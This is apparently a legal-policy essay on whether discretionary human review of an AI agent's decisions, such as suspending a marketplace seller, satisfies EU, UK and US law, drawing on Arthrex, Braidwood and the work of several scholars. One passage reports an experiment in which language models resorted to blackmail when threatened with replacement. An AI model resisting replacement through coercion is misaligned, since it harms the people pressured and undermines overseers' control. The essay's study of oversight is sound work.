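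The marketplace's agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act. The Act's high-risk list includes AI systems that evaluate workers, allocate tasks to them or end their contracts, which could include a system for suspending drivers. But the phone seller sells goods, not her labour, and the list doesn't otherwise include systems for suspending shops.

### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, matters more to the marketplace, and it protects companies as well as individuals. Under Article 20, a platform must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after it restricts their content or suspends their account for illegal content or a breach of its terms. It must handle complaints promptly and not arbitrarily, reverse wrong decisions and give each complainant a reasoned answer. Platforms run by small companies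 are exempt from these duties.

Article 20(6) adds that suitably qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and that platforms may not make these decisions solely by automated means. Neither the agent nor a second AI system may therefore reject the phone seller's complaint on its own. The wording leaves some doubt about how much a person must do. A platform might argue that an AI system can draft the answers as long as an employee supervises the process and approves them. Such a check could achieve very little, because people often approve what software recommends.

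People who report illegal content can also use the complaint system to dispute the platform's decision to leave it up. A buyer who reports counterfeit chargers can therefore challenge the agent's decision to clear the seller. This covers some mistakes that no seller would petition about.

### What happened when users went to an outside body

Under Article 21 of the DSA, users can also take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* shows that this right can be of little use if the platform doesn't hand over the evidence.

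The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes in those 12 months, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made 10,285 decisions:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Centre saw the content and overturned the platform's decision | 1,714 | 17% |
| Centre saw the content and upheld the platform's decision | 1,193 | 12% |
| Platform supplied no content, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |

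When the Centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. This reversal rate does not measure how often the platform was wrong. Adding the default decisions would raise the "overturn rate" to 88%, but nobody examined the merits of those cases.

The process worked least well for account suspensions. More than 5,000 disputes about them were eligible, but the Centre reviewed fewer than 150 because platforms rarely supplied the relevant content. Sometimes a platform couldn't find the post that had led to the suspension, and sometimes it sent only the user's profile text, which was of little use. The Centre overturned about a third of the suspensions it reviewed.

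A default decision in the user's favour doesn't reopen the account either. The Centre's decisions aren't binding, though platforms must engage with the process in good faith. The Centre still doesn't get consistent information about whether platforms comply. Three civil society groups obtained more than 1,000 decisions about content that platforms had left up, and the Centre knew of only a handful that platforms had implemented.

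The Centre has an interest in presenting its work as necessary, and it blames the platforms for most of these problems. Work on common standards was under way in 2026. Even so, the outcome suggests the marketplace should test whether it can retrieve the complete file for any suspension before it promises anyone an outside review.

### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK had the same Article 22 as the EU until the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new rules apply to decisions made since 5 February 2026.

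A company may now let an agent make significant decisions about people on a wider range of legal grounds, with tighter limits when the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. The company must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, have a human intervene and contest it. These safeguards apply if the decision is "solely automated", which the Act defines as having no meaningful human involvement. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases meet that test.

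In March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, with its own criteria for human involvement. For every decision, the person involved should review it in time to affect it, have the authority and discretion to change it, understand the system's limits and consider the relevant data. Designing the system or checking a few of its decisions doesn't count. By this standard, if a panel reviews 0.2% of suspensions, the other 99.8% are not human decisions.

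Offering an appeal does not change how the law classifies the original decision. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system sets credit limits and a person reviews a limit only if the customer challenges it. The ICO treats the original decision as lacking meaningful human involvement.

The draft might not cover decisions made by crude, fixed rules. If a business decides which payment cards it accepts and software applies that choice, the ICO regards the decision as human. A marketplace could make the same argument about a fixed rule that closes any shop whose invoices lack a tax number. It would have a much weaker case for an agent that judges whether an invoice is forged. Sellers would then have fewer rights under the cruder system, which would be odd, and a regulator might well reject the argument if the rule took away someone's income.

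ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) tells organisations to apply the safeguards consistently after an automated decision, not "on an ad hoc discretionary basis". Spot checks don't satisfy the right to human intervention, because the affected person must be able to start the review. For the same reason, call-ups and random audits can't replace a response to that person's request, even if they are useful for other purposes.

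The reviewer should have the original facts, any new evidence from the affected person, and the power to change the outcome. The organisation has a month to act on the request and can take two more months if the request is complex. The ICO also recommends monitoring the results, since frequent reversals may indicate a fault in the system.

These criteria aren't settled law. The consultation on the draft closed in May 2026, and the ICO planned to publish a final version that summer. The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* doesn't expect the code to take effect before 2027. The ICO's draft impact assessment, ICO (2026), notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

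The Act treats the police and the intelligence services differently. The police can withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This is a sensible substitute, since someone who doesn't know about a decision can't ask for a review. The marketplace could do the same when explaining a suspension would warn a fraud ring.

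For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process includes no opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence it. A decision might therefore not count as entirely automated even if the official who had that opportunity never used it. This rule comes closest, of those discussed here, to accepting discretionary review as sufficient.

### Colorado, California and Arizona

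The United States has no general federal right to human review of automated decisions, and state laws differ considerably.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws, and his order specifically mentioned Colorado's, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026).

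Colorado's law is broader than the European rules in one respect, because it applies whenever an automated system "materially influences" a decision, even if a person makes it. To meet that test, the system's output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor. A British lender, by contrast, can avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a competent person make each one.

After an unfavourable decision, the affected person can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained and have authority to override the decision. They must also consider the relevant primary evidence available, understand the main factors behind the system's output and not default to that output. The last requirement is an unusual attempt to legislate against automation bias. Compliance would be hard to prove in a single case, but a lender could support its claim by testing whether reviewers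 catch planted mistakes.

However, companies have to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender might argue that reviewing a refused $300 loan costs more than the loan is worth. Accepting that argument would give companies back some of the discretion that the right seems to remove. The state attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027, and these may settle the point. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a rejected borrower can't sue under it.

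The law covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It doesn't cover selling goods online, and it excludes content moderation and activities related to fraud-prevention technology. It would therefore give no right to human review to a phone seller in Colorado who lost her shop over supposedly forged invoices.

California's privacy regulations require businesses, from January 2027, to let people opt out of having automated technology make significant decisions about them. DLA Piper (2026) explains that a business can avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. A panel that can refuse to hear the appeal would be very unlikely to qualify. According to DLA Piper, the regulations don't cover insurance or essential government services, which Colorado's law does.

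Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review a claim individually before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and can't rely solely on a recommendation from another source. Patients don't have to ask for this review, which matters because very few of them appeal denials, as the American insurance figures showed.

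### The marketplace in the EU

If the phone seller lives in the EU, the marketplace must first decide whether its agent can suspend her without a human. It could have a person make every decision. At 20 minutes each, 100,000 suspensions a month would take about 33,000 hours, or the working time of some 200 full-time employees.

The other option is to let the agent suspend sellers under the contract exception and have people review cases on request. In a busy month with 5,000 petitions, the reviews would take about 1,700 hours, which is the work of ten to eleven full-time employees. In a quiet month with 310 petitions, one employee would be enough.

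The second option carries a legal risk, because the marketplace must show that an automated suspension is necessary for its contract with the seller. The argument for necessity is fairly strong if the seller seems to be selling chargers that could catch fire, since waiting for a person could endanger buyers. It is much weaker if her invoice lacks a tax number and a reviewer could look at it the next day. The marketplace might therefore let the agent act alone only in urgent cases and send the rest to routine reviewers first.

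Holding a seller's earnings while a reviewer decides would be milder than closing her shop, but it might still count as a significant decision. The ICO considers that an automated freeze on a bank account can be one, and an EU regulator could reason similarly about a seller's income.

The DSA sets most of the procedure after a suspension. The marketplace must give the phone seller specific reasons and disclose its use of automated means. She has at least six months to complain, free of charge, so the seven-day deadline considered earlier would be unlawful. A routine reviewer with authority to reopen the shop should examine her invoices and her supplier's statement, then send her a reasoned decision, ideally within the GDPR's one-month limit. If she loses, the marketplace must tell her that she can go to an outside dispute body. She can also go to court.

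Another EU law, the platform-to-business regulation, also gives business users a right to reasons and a complaint process. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the Council's position on the Digital Omnibus would repeal parts of this regulation. The DSA's complaint rules would still cover the phone seller.

The panel can choose cases freely only above this level. It can take the phone seller's case to settle how the agent should treat blank tax fields, or decline it because a routine reviewer has already given her an answer. It can also use 50 of its 200 reviews on a random sample without depriving anyone of a legal right. If it declines her case, it should tell her in its letter that the routine reviewer's decision still stands and that she still has the right to take the dispute elsewhere.

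### Which decisions carry a right to review

The table applies the laws discussed above. Other laws, such as those on discrimination or consumer contracts, may give people further rights.

| Decision | Legal position | Can discretionary review be the only human review? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent suspends a self-employed seller in the EU | Right to human review | No |
| An agent refuses an online credit application in the UK | Right to human review | No |
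| A Colorado lender refuses a loan largely because of an AI score (from January 2027) | Right to human review where commercially reasonable | Only where individual review would not be commercially reasonable |
| A Californian landlord's system rejects a tenant (from January 2027) | Right to opt out, unless the landlord offers a human appeal | Only if tenants can opt out |
| An Arizona insurer denies a claim as medically unnecessary | Human review before the denial, without a request | No |
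| An EU employer rejects an applicant after a person has properly considered a high-risk system's ranking (from December 2027) | Duty of oversight, plus a right to an explanation | Yes, if the employer also oversees the system |
| An agent suspends a seller in Colorado for suspected fraud | Neither, under the state's AI law | Yes |
| A coding agent edits files in its user's own project | Neither | Yes |

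The coding agent is in the last row because it makes no significant decision about a person. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the similar example of an AI tool that summarises a meeting and in most cases falls outside the rules on automated decisions.

An organisation whose agents handle personal data still has other duties. In October 2026 the ICO asked for evidence about AI agents and set out its current expectations. It wants organisations to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and to set permissions and approval thresholds that match the risk, and it suggests registering each agent to an owner, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). These duties are to control the agent and don't entitle anyone to a review. If the same coding agent began screening job applicants for its user, the applicants could have a right to review from its first rejection.

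## Whether review without a right of appeal is enough

If the law doesn't give the phone seller a right to an answer, the marketplace can let its agent suspend her and let the panel choose whether to take up her petition. Whether this is enough depends on the purpose of the review.

Review can serve four purposes. It can correct an individual error, which for the phone seller means reopening her shop. It can keep the agent under human authority, so that a person answers for what it does. It can settle what the rules mean, for instance whether a missing tax number proves forgery. It can also give the affected person a hearing, where she can put her case to someone able to change the outcome and get a reply. Discretionary review serves some of these purposes much better than others, so a marketplace could truthfully advertise "human oversight" while leaving most wrongly suspended sellers without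 a remedy.

### Settling what the rules mean

Discretionary review is well suited to settling rules. The panel needs only one good case to decide how the agent should treat blank tax fields, and hearing from 299 more sellers with the same problem would add little to its reasoning. But the right case has to reach the panel, and the Colombian cartoon case showed that successful appeals at a lower level can keep a higher body from seeing a fault.

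Giving every seller a right to appeal to the panel itself would make this job harder. If the panel has about 220 hours a month and 5,000 sellers appeal in a month, it can spend less than three minutes on each. The Supreme Court's *United States v. Arthrex, Inc.* (2021) recounts an early example of the problem. In 1790 Congress put a board of three senior officials, including Thomas Jefferson, in charge of granting patents. Jefferson admitted that lack of time had forced him to give "undue & uninformed opinions" on valuable rights. Three years later Congress replaced the board with a routine registration process, under which the government issued many invalid patents.

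### Arthrex and the power to review

The Arthrex case concerned human authority over decisions. Arthrex, a medical device company, held a patent on a device for reattaching soft tissue to bone without tying a knot. Three administrative patent judges at the U.S. patent office ruled the patent invalid. On appeal, Arthrex argued for the first time that the Constitution did not allow officials appointed the way these judges were to have the final word.

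Under the Constitution, the President appoints "principal" officers with the Senate's consent, while Congress may let a department head appoint "inferior" ones. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026) explains that an inferior officer is someone whose work one or more principal officers direct and supervise at some level. The Secretary of Commerce had appointed the patent judges as inferior officers. The patent office's Director set their pay, chose which of them heard a case and issued the regulations they followed, but neither he nor any other senior official in the executive branch could overturn their decisions.

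Five justices held that inferior officers could not have such unreviewable power. They reasoned that the President answers to the voters, through a chain of command, for how the executive branch uses its power. If nobody above the patent judges can change a decision, nobody above them is responsible for it. The government replied that the Director could get the result he wanted indirectly, for example by adding sympathetic judges to a panel for a rehearing. The Court thought this would make it even less clear who was responsible, and would give the parties neither an impartial decision from experts nor an open decision from an accountable official.

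The Supreme Court's remedy was to let the Director review the judges' decisions. The discretion to review them was enough, so the Court did not require him to review them all.

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, and three other justices joined most of his argument. According to *United States v. Arthrex*, a summary by the law firm Sterne Kessler, he thought the judges were already inferior officers because they ranked below the Director and the Secretary and worked under their supervision. The Director could write the procedural rules, set pay, influence who sat on each panel and decide which rulings counted as precedents. Thomas did not think a principal officer also had to be able to review each decision directly.

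The marketplace's managers hold similar powers over its agent. They write its instructions, choose the underlying model and decide which of the panel's rulings it must follow. By Thomas's reasoning, those powers might be enough supervision. The majority's standard is more useful to the phone seller, because a manager who can change the agent's instructions but can't reopen the seller's shop can always blame the agent for keeping it closed.

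### Braidwood and the threat of removal

Four years later, in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, a group of 16 volunteers that makes recommendations about preventive health care. If the Task Force gives a service such as diabetes screening an "A" or "B" grade, most health insurers must cover it at no cost to the patient. Braidwood, a health and wellness business that objected to covering some of these services, argued that the members were principal officers whom the President should have appointed.

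Six justices disagreed, for two main reasons. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can remove the Task Force's members at will, and the Court has long assumed that an official's wish to keep the job creates a "here-and-now subservience" to whoever can take it away. The Secretary can also block a recommendation during the year or more before it binds insurers. The Court repeated that a superior need not review every decision, and it did not matter that the Secretary could not force the Task Force to award a particular grade.

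A statute describes the Task Force as "independent", and a lower court had concluded that its members could not be both independent and supervised. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the members could form their own view of the evidence and the Secretary could then decide whether that view took effect.

Thomas dissented again, this time with Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch. According to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, he held that the members are principal officers and that Congress had not explicitly given the Secretary the power to appoint them. According to the majority opinion, he also argued that the Task Force lies outside the Public Health Service, so the statutes that put that service under the Secretary don't apply to it. A marketplace could have a similar dispute if its panel's powers rested on general language about "oversight". It would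 be safer to state explicitly that the panel can overturn any suspension.

### What these cases leave out

*Arthrex* and *Braidwood* are about who is accountable for a decision, so they don't show that discretionary review is fair to the losing party. In *Arthrex*, the Supreme Court sent the case back so that the acting Director could decide whether to rehear it, and refused the company a new hearing before different patent judges. The Court did not have to decide whether the original three judges had ruled correctly on the patent.

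A company that loses at the patent office can also appeal to a court, the Federal Circuit. In *Arthrex*, the Supreme Court held that this appeal could not make up for the missing supervision, because the patent office's judges were exercising executive power and someone in the executive branch had to be responsible for it. Nor does the Director's power to step in replace the company's appeal. A marketplace that cited *Arthrex* to justify a purely discretionary panel would be leaving out the right of appeal that companies have at the patent office.

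The timing differs too. The Secretary has at least a year to block a recommendation before it binds anyone, while the marketplace's panel reviews a suspension after the shop has closed. The doctrine concerns officers of the U.S. government, so it applies to a private company's software only by analogy.

### Whether an unused power supervises an AI agent

A superior who rarely intervenes can still control an official who expects to be overruled or dismissed for a bad decision. The official tries to work out what the superior would want and often does it without being told. But an AI agent has no professional reputation to lose (see the discussion of lower courts), may have no information about the panel, and may not remember in later cases that the panel reversed it.

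In Gomez's blackmail experiment, language models behaved much better when they had a channel that promised a pause and an independent review. But they were responding to a description of review, and would presumably have behaved the same way if nobody had been staffing the channel. The threat of removal is an even less reliable form of control. The models in that scenario often resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. An invented scenario can't show how a marketplace's agent would behave, but this one doesn't support the idea that the prospect of replacement makes software obedient.

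The panel's power therefore works mainly by influencing managers and engineers. Managers who expect the panel to examine suspensions have a reason to write better instructions, and engineers can turn its past rulings into tests. If the panel has never used its power, they have little reason to take it seriously, and nobody knows whether the records are complete or whether an order to reopen a shop would work.

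A panel that rarely intervenes can still provide real supervision, provided it regularly reviews the agent's decisions and can act on what it finds. Suppose it reads 50 random suspensions a month, finds one error and leaves the agent running. Its members have made a decision about the agent and can be held accountable for it. A panel that reads nothing because no newspaper has complained may have a similar record of interventions without having made any such decision.

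### The case for a right to contest

This kind of supervision does little for most wrongly suspended sellers, because the panel can review at most a tenth of their cases. It also doesn't guarantee any seller that someone will consider her evidence.

Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that people should have an individual right to challenge significant decisions made by AI. They note that American proposals have mostly addressed AI systems as a whole, through rules that apply before a system is used or through general governance. They want the individual right as well as those measures. They model it on due process, the principle that a government must follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property, and they see merit in extending it to decisions by private companies.

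They classify ways of contesting a decision along two scales, from precise rules to broad standards and from procedure to substance. A promise by the marketplace that a named employee will reply within 14 days would be a rule, while a promise of "fair consideration within a reasonable time" would be a standard. A procedural right would determine who must read the phone seller's petition and when, and a substantive right would determine when she is entitled to have her shop back. A seller with only a procedural right may get a prompt and courteous reply that leaves a bad rule in place, and one with only a substantive right may have no practical way to get her shop back.

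*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil that shows why such a right matters. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Under discretionary review, the phone seller would depend on similar luck, whereas a right to contest would let her oblige someone to look into her case.

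She would also need evidence. The marketplace could let her ask what the agent would have decided if a single fact had been different, such as whether the invoice had a tax number. The answer could show her what to dispute. The marketplace would have to limit the number of questions, since forgers could use the same service to improve their invoices.

### Huq's objections

Huq doubts that anyone should have a general right to a human decision. He considers whether accuracy, participation and reason-giving, individual treatment, or effects on society could justify one, and concludes that none does. People already choose how to build and use a machine-learning system, so he thinks the dispute is better understood as one about when humans become involved. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

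Huq discusses appeals in *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, a Psyche essay for a general audience. He warns that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes, citing a line of research that began with the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954.

This could happen to the marketplace. Suppose 100 sellers petition and 20 of them have a good case. The accurate reviewer assumed earlier, who reverses 80% of wrong suspensions and 5% of right ones, would correct 16 mistakes and make four new ones. Reviewers who performed like the experts in the *EduPanel* study would correct about nine and make eight. If only ten of the 100 sellers had a good case, these weaker reviewers would correct about four mistakes and make nine, and the sellers as a group would be better off with the agent alone.

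However, much of the evidence in Meehl's tradition compares a person's judgement with a formula's prediction. The phone seller offers her supplier's signed statement, which the agent didn't have. A reviewer who telephones the supplier is adding information rather than guessing again from the same file. Huq's objection is therefore a much stronger reason to test reviewers and base reversals on evidence than to refuse her a review.

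Huq also objects that individual appeals favour people with money and confidence. He expects that if families could appeal exam grades predicted by an algorithm, wealthier parents would appeal more, including when their children's low grades were correct. Fallible reviewers would raise some of those grades anyway, while poorer students would keep grades that were wrongly low.

The same pattern could appear in the marketplace. Suppose 200 of its 2,000 wrongly suspended sellers are large businesses, and half of them petition, while only 2% of the 1,800 small sellers do. If reviewers correct 80% of the mistakes brought to them, they would reinstate 80 large sellers, or 40% of those wrongly suspended, and about 29 small ones, or under 2%.

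This is a strong objection to relying on appeals alone, but it also applies to discretionary review. The panel would choose from the same petitions, and large sellers would probably write better ones. Rich sellers would also have another opportunity, because the panel could show favouritism when choosing cases. Simple forms, notices in the seller's own language and help with petitions would reduce the gap between large and small sellers. When one seller's appeal exposed a fault, the marketplace could also reopen similar cases without waiting for petitions.

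Huq's remedy is to check how the whole system performs, through a mandatory audit or an ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints. His best evidence comes from Michigan, which in 2013 introduced MiDAS, a computer system for handling unemployment claims. The algorithm alone labelled 40,195 claims as fraudulent, and about 85% of those labels were false. When staff worked with the system, about 44% of the fraud findings were still false. An audit of 50 of the automated cases would on average have found about 42 false accusations, enough to justify stopping the system at once.

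But stopping MiDAS would not have refunded anyone's penalty. Roughly 34,000 of those labels were false, and correcting them meant going back to individual claims. Calibration has a similar limit in the marketplace. A well-calibrated agent is right in 98% of the cases in which it claims 98% confidence, but it can't identify the 2% it gets wrong. The phone seller may know that her case is one of them. Audits and individual appeals draw on different information, so the marketplace has good reason to use both.

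### Coglianese's right to a better decision

*A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay in The Regulatory Review by University of Pennsylvania law professor Cary Coglianese, is mostly a defence of Huq's article, so it isn't independent support for it. Coglianese sees at least an initial case against any right to a human decision when a machine does better than people on the measures that matter. He expects people may eventually demand a right to be judged by machines.

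Huq gives an example in which a preference for human decisions did harm. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to relying on people, who found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

Even if the agent is the better decision-maker, a right of appeal can leave it to make the first decision in all 100,000 cases, with people reviewing only those that sellers dispute. The agent alone should therefore be compared with the agent followed by a tested reviewer who has new evidence. If the agent alone does better on disputed cases, the marketplace should be able to show it with the random sample and the planted test cases described earlier.

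Coglianese also questions whether a human hearing respects people more. He quotes Huq's observation that it can be humiliating to go before an official who quickly ranks you and discusses your faults, and that some people might prefer an impersonal machine. He adds that eBay has an entirely automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers, and that people who have used it are more inclined to return to the site than people who never had a dispute.

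This is a fair warning that not all human contact feels like a hearing. A tired employee who sends the phone seller a standard refusal has hardly given her a hearing. But the eBay tool settles disputes between users, whereas her dispute is with the marketplace, which wrote the rules and runs the agent. She might gladly accept a quick automated re-examination of new documents. If she loses, the marketplace should let her go on to a person, because a second system may misread the same invoice.

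Huq notes that officials also make many important decisions, including denials of certiorari, without giving reasons. That comparison doesn't justify withholding reasons in a marketplace with no lower level of review, where the phone seller may not have received reasons from anyone.

The whole comparison faces a more basic objection. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), a book chapter on automated adjudication, argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights because some calculation suggests they would be "better off". On this view, if an agent cut the number of wrong suspensions from 3,000 to 2,000, the marketplace would still owe those 2,000 sellers a way to challenge their suspensions, and could not escape that duty by putting a waiver in its terms of service. The argument is strongest where the decision affects someone's livelihood, and much weaker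 where it delays a minor refund by a day.

### Lessons from administrative law

If an agent decides well enough to keep the work, its operator still needs terms for delegating that work. Caputo (2025) looks for such terms in American administrative law in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, which predates his proposal for auditing agencies' AI systems. He compares AI systems to expert agencies, which know more than the legislature that created them and may drift from its purposes. The paper is about using AI to govern AI, and he calls the analysis preliminary, so it doesn't say which decisions the law now permits an agent to make. But several of its lessons also apply to the marketplace.

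Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates major questions. By analogy, the marketplace could let its agent apply a stated test for forged invoices but not decide which kinds of conduct deserve suspension. Caputo also suggests that the rules for some matters, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, might have to come from humans, or from AI systems under significant human instruction and oversight. An AI system could still research and propose a risk threshold, but an accountable person might have to accept or reject it.

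Courts often can't tell whether an expert agency reached the right answer, so they check whether it considered the whole record and gave its true reasons rather than plausible ones invented afterwards. The second requirement is hard for an AI agent to meet because its explanation may leave out what drove the decision. Caputo hopes that examining a model's internal workings or monitoring its written reasoning will help, and might eventually offer a better guarantee than human agencies can.

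Agencies must hear from the people they affect, who may have local knowledge that the agency lacks. Agencies invite comments on proposed rules and must follow fair procedures when they decide individual cases. Caputo describes limited delegation, bounded by processes such as these. Discretionary review by a superior is at most one such process, and an operator who adopted it alone would leave out the ones that let affected people speak.

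### The agentic referee

Several designs between a purely discretionary panel and a full appeal for everyone give people some right to human attention. In *The agentic referee* (2026), the California judge Karin Schwartz proposes one for disputes over discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over information. In the court department where she presided until recently, the first available date for a motion was more than four months away.

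If both sides consented, an AI system would read the same record as the judge and propose a ruling on each request, with reasons. Either side could object to any part of the proposal, and the judge would then have to decide the disputed parts independently. In a dispute with hundreds of requests, the judge might have to decide only a handful.

Schwartz's design restores individual correction and a hearing for anyone who objects. It costs less than ordinary judging only if the parties accept most of the proposals. The parts nobody objects to are also a problem, because California's court rules call for "reasonable steps" to verify AI-generated material. If that means the judge must personally check the whole proposal first, most of the saving disappears. Schwartz suggests that vetting the system beforehand, disclosing its output to both sides and guaranteeing a fresh decision on any objection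 could together be enough, but she acknowledges that the rules may need to change.

She would have a judge decide the most serious sanctions from the start. She also limits the process to parties with lawyers and roughly equal capacity, because the process depends on both sides being able to find mistakes. The marketplace doesn't meet that condition. Sellers who don't respond may simply have missed the email, and no opponent can object when the agent wrongly clears a counterfeiter. Sellers' consent would also mean little if they had to give it to open a shop.

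The marketplace could still adopt the central rule, that a person must decide whenever someone objects. With 5,000 objections a month, this would take about 1,700 hours of staff time, the same as the reviews on request in the EU. If objecting also kept the shop open, many fraudsters would object to delay closure, and if half of all sellers objected, the work would need more than 100 full-time employees. The marketplace could reduce the incentive to stall by holding a seller's takings until someone had decided.

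### A short reading for everyone, or a full appeal for some

A cheaper design guarantees that a person reads every petition briefly, while the panel still chooses which cases to review in full. At five minutes each, 5,000 petitions would take about 420 hours, or the work of two or three employees. Every petitioner would get a limited hearing. The panel can't take every case that deserves a closer look, so the brief readings will correct mistakes only if the person doing them can reopen a shop when the error is obvious.

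In five minutes, a reader can notice that the agent confused two companies with similar names, but can't reach a supplier by telephone. The reader may also come to agree with the agent by habit. To guard against this, the reader should at least write a sentence responding to the seller's main point, which would be hard to do without reading her petition.

The other possibility is a full right of appeal for grave or irreversible decisions only. American courts have made similar distinctions. According to Huq, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in 2016 that an algorithm's risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. The marketplace could let every seller appeal if the agent permanently closes their shop. If 500 of the 5,000 petitions concerned such closures and each appeal took an hour, the appeals would take 500 hours, the work of about three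 employees.

This design gives the most attention to the people with the most to lose, but someone has to decide what counts as grave. A three-week suspension may ruin a small dealer and barely affect a large one. The marketplace could also avoid appeals by calling every closure temporary. A fixed limit would help, for example by treating any suspension longer than 14 days as permanent for appeals.

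| Design | Staff time with 5,000 objections or petitions | What it restores | Who is still left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any objection obliges a person to decide | About 1,700 hours | Individual correction and a hearing | Sellers who don't object |
| Short reading of every petition, with discretion over full review | About 420 hours, plus the panel's time | A limited hearing, and correction of obvious mistakes | Sellers whose cases need more investigation |
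| Full appeal for permanent closures only | About 500 hours, plus the panel's time | Individual correction and a hearing in the gravest cases | Sellers with shorter suspensions |

Combining the last two designs would take about 900 hours a month, a little over half the time needed to decide every objection. The phone seller's objection would get a short reading within days, and if her shop were still closed after two weeks, she would get a full appeal to a routine reviewer. All three designs leave the panel free to choose its own cases, so it can keep settling rules and checking the agent at random. None of them helps a seller who never learns that she can object, who is still protected only by the random sample and the reopening of similar cases.
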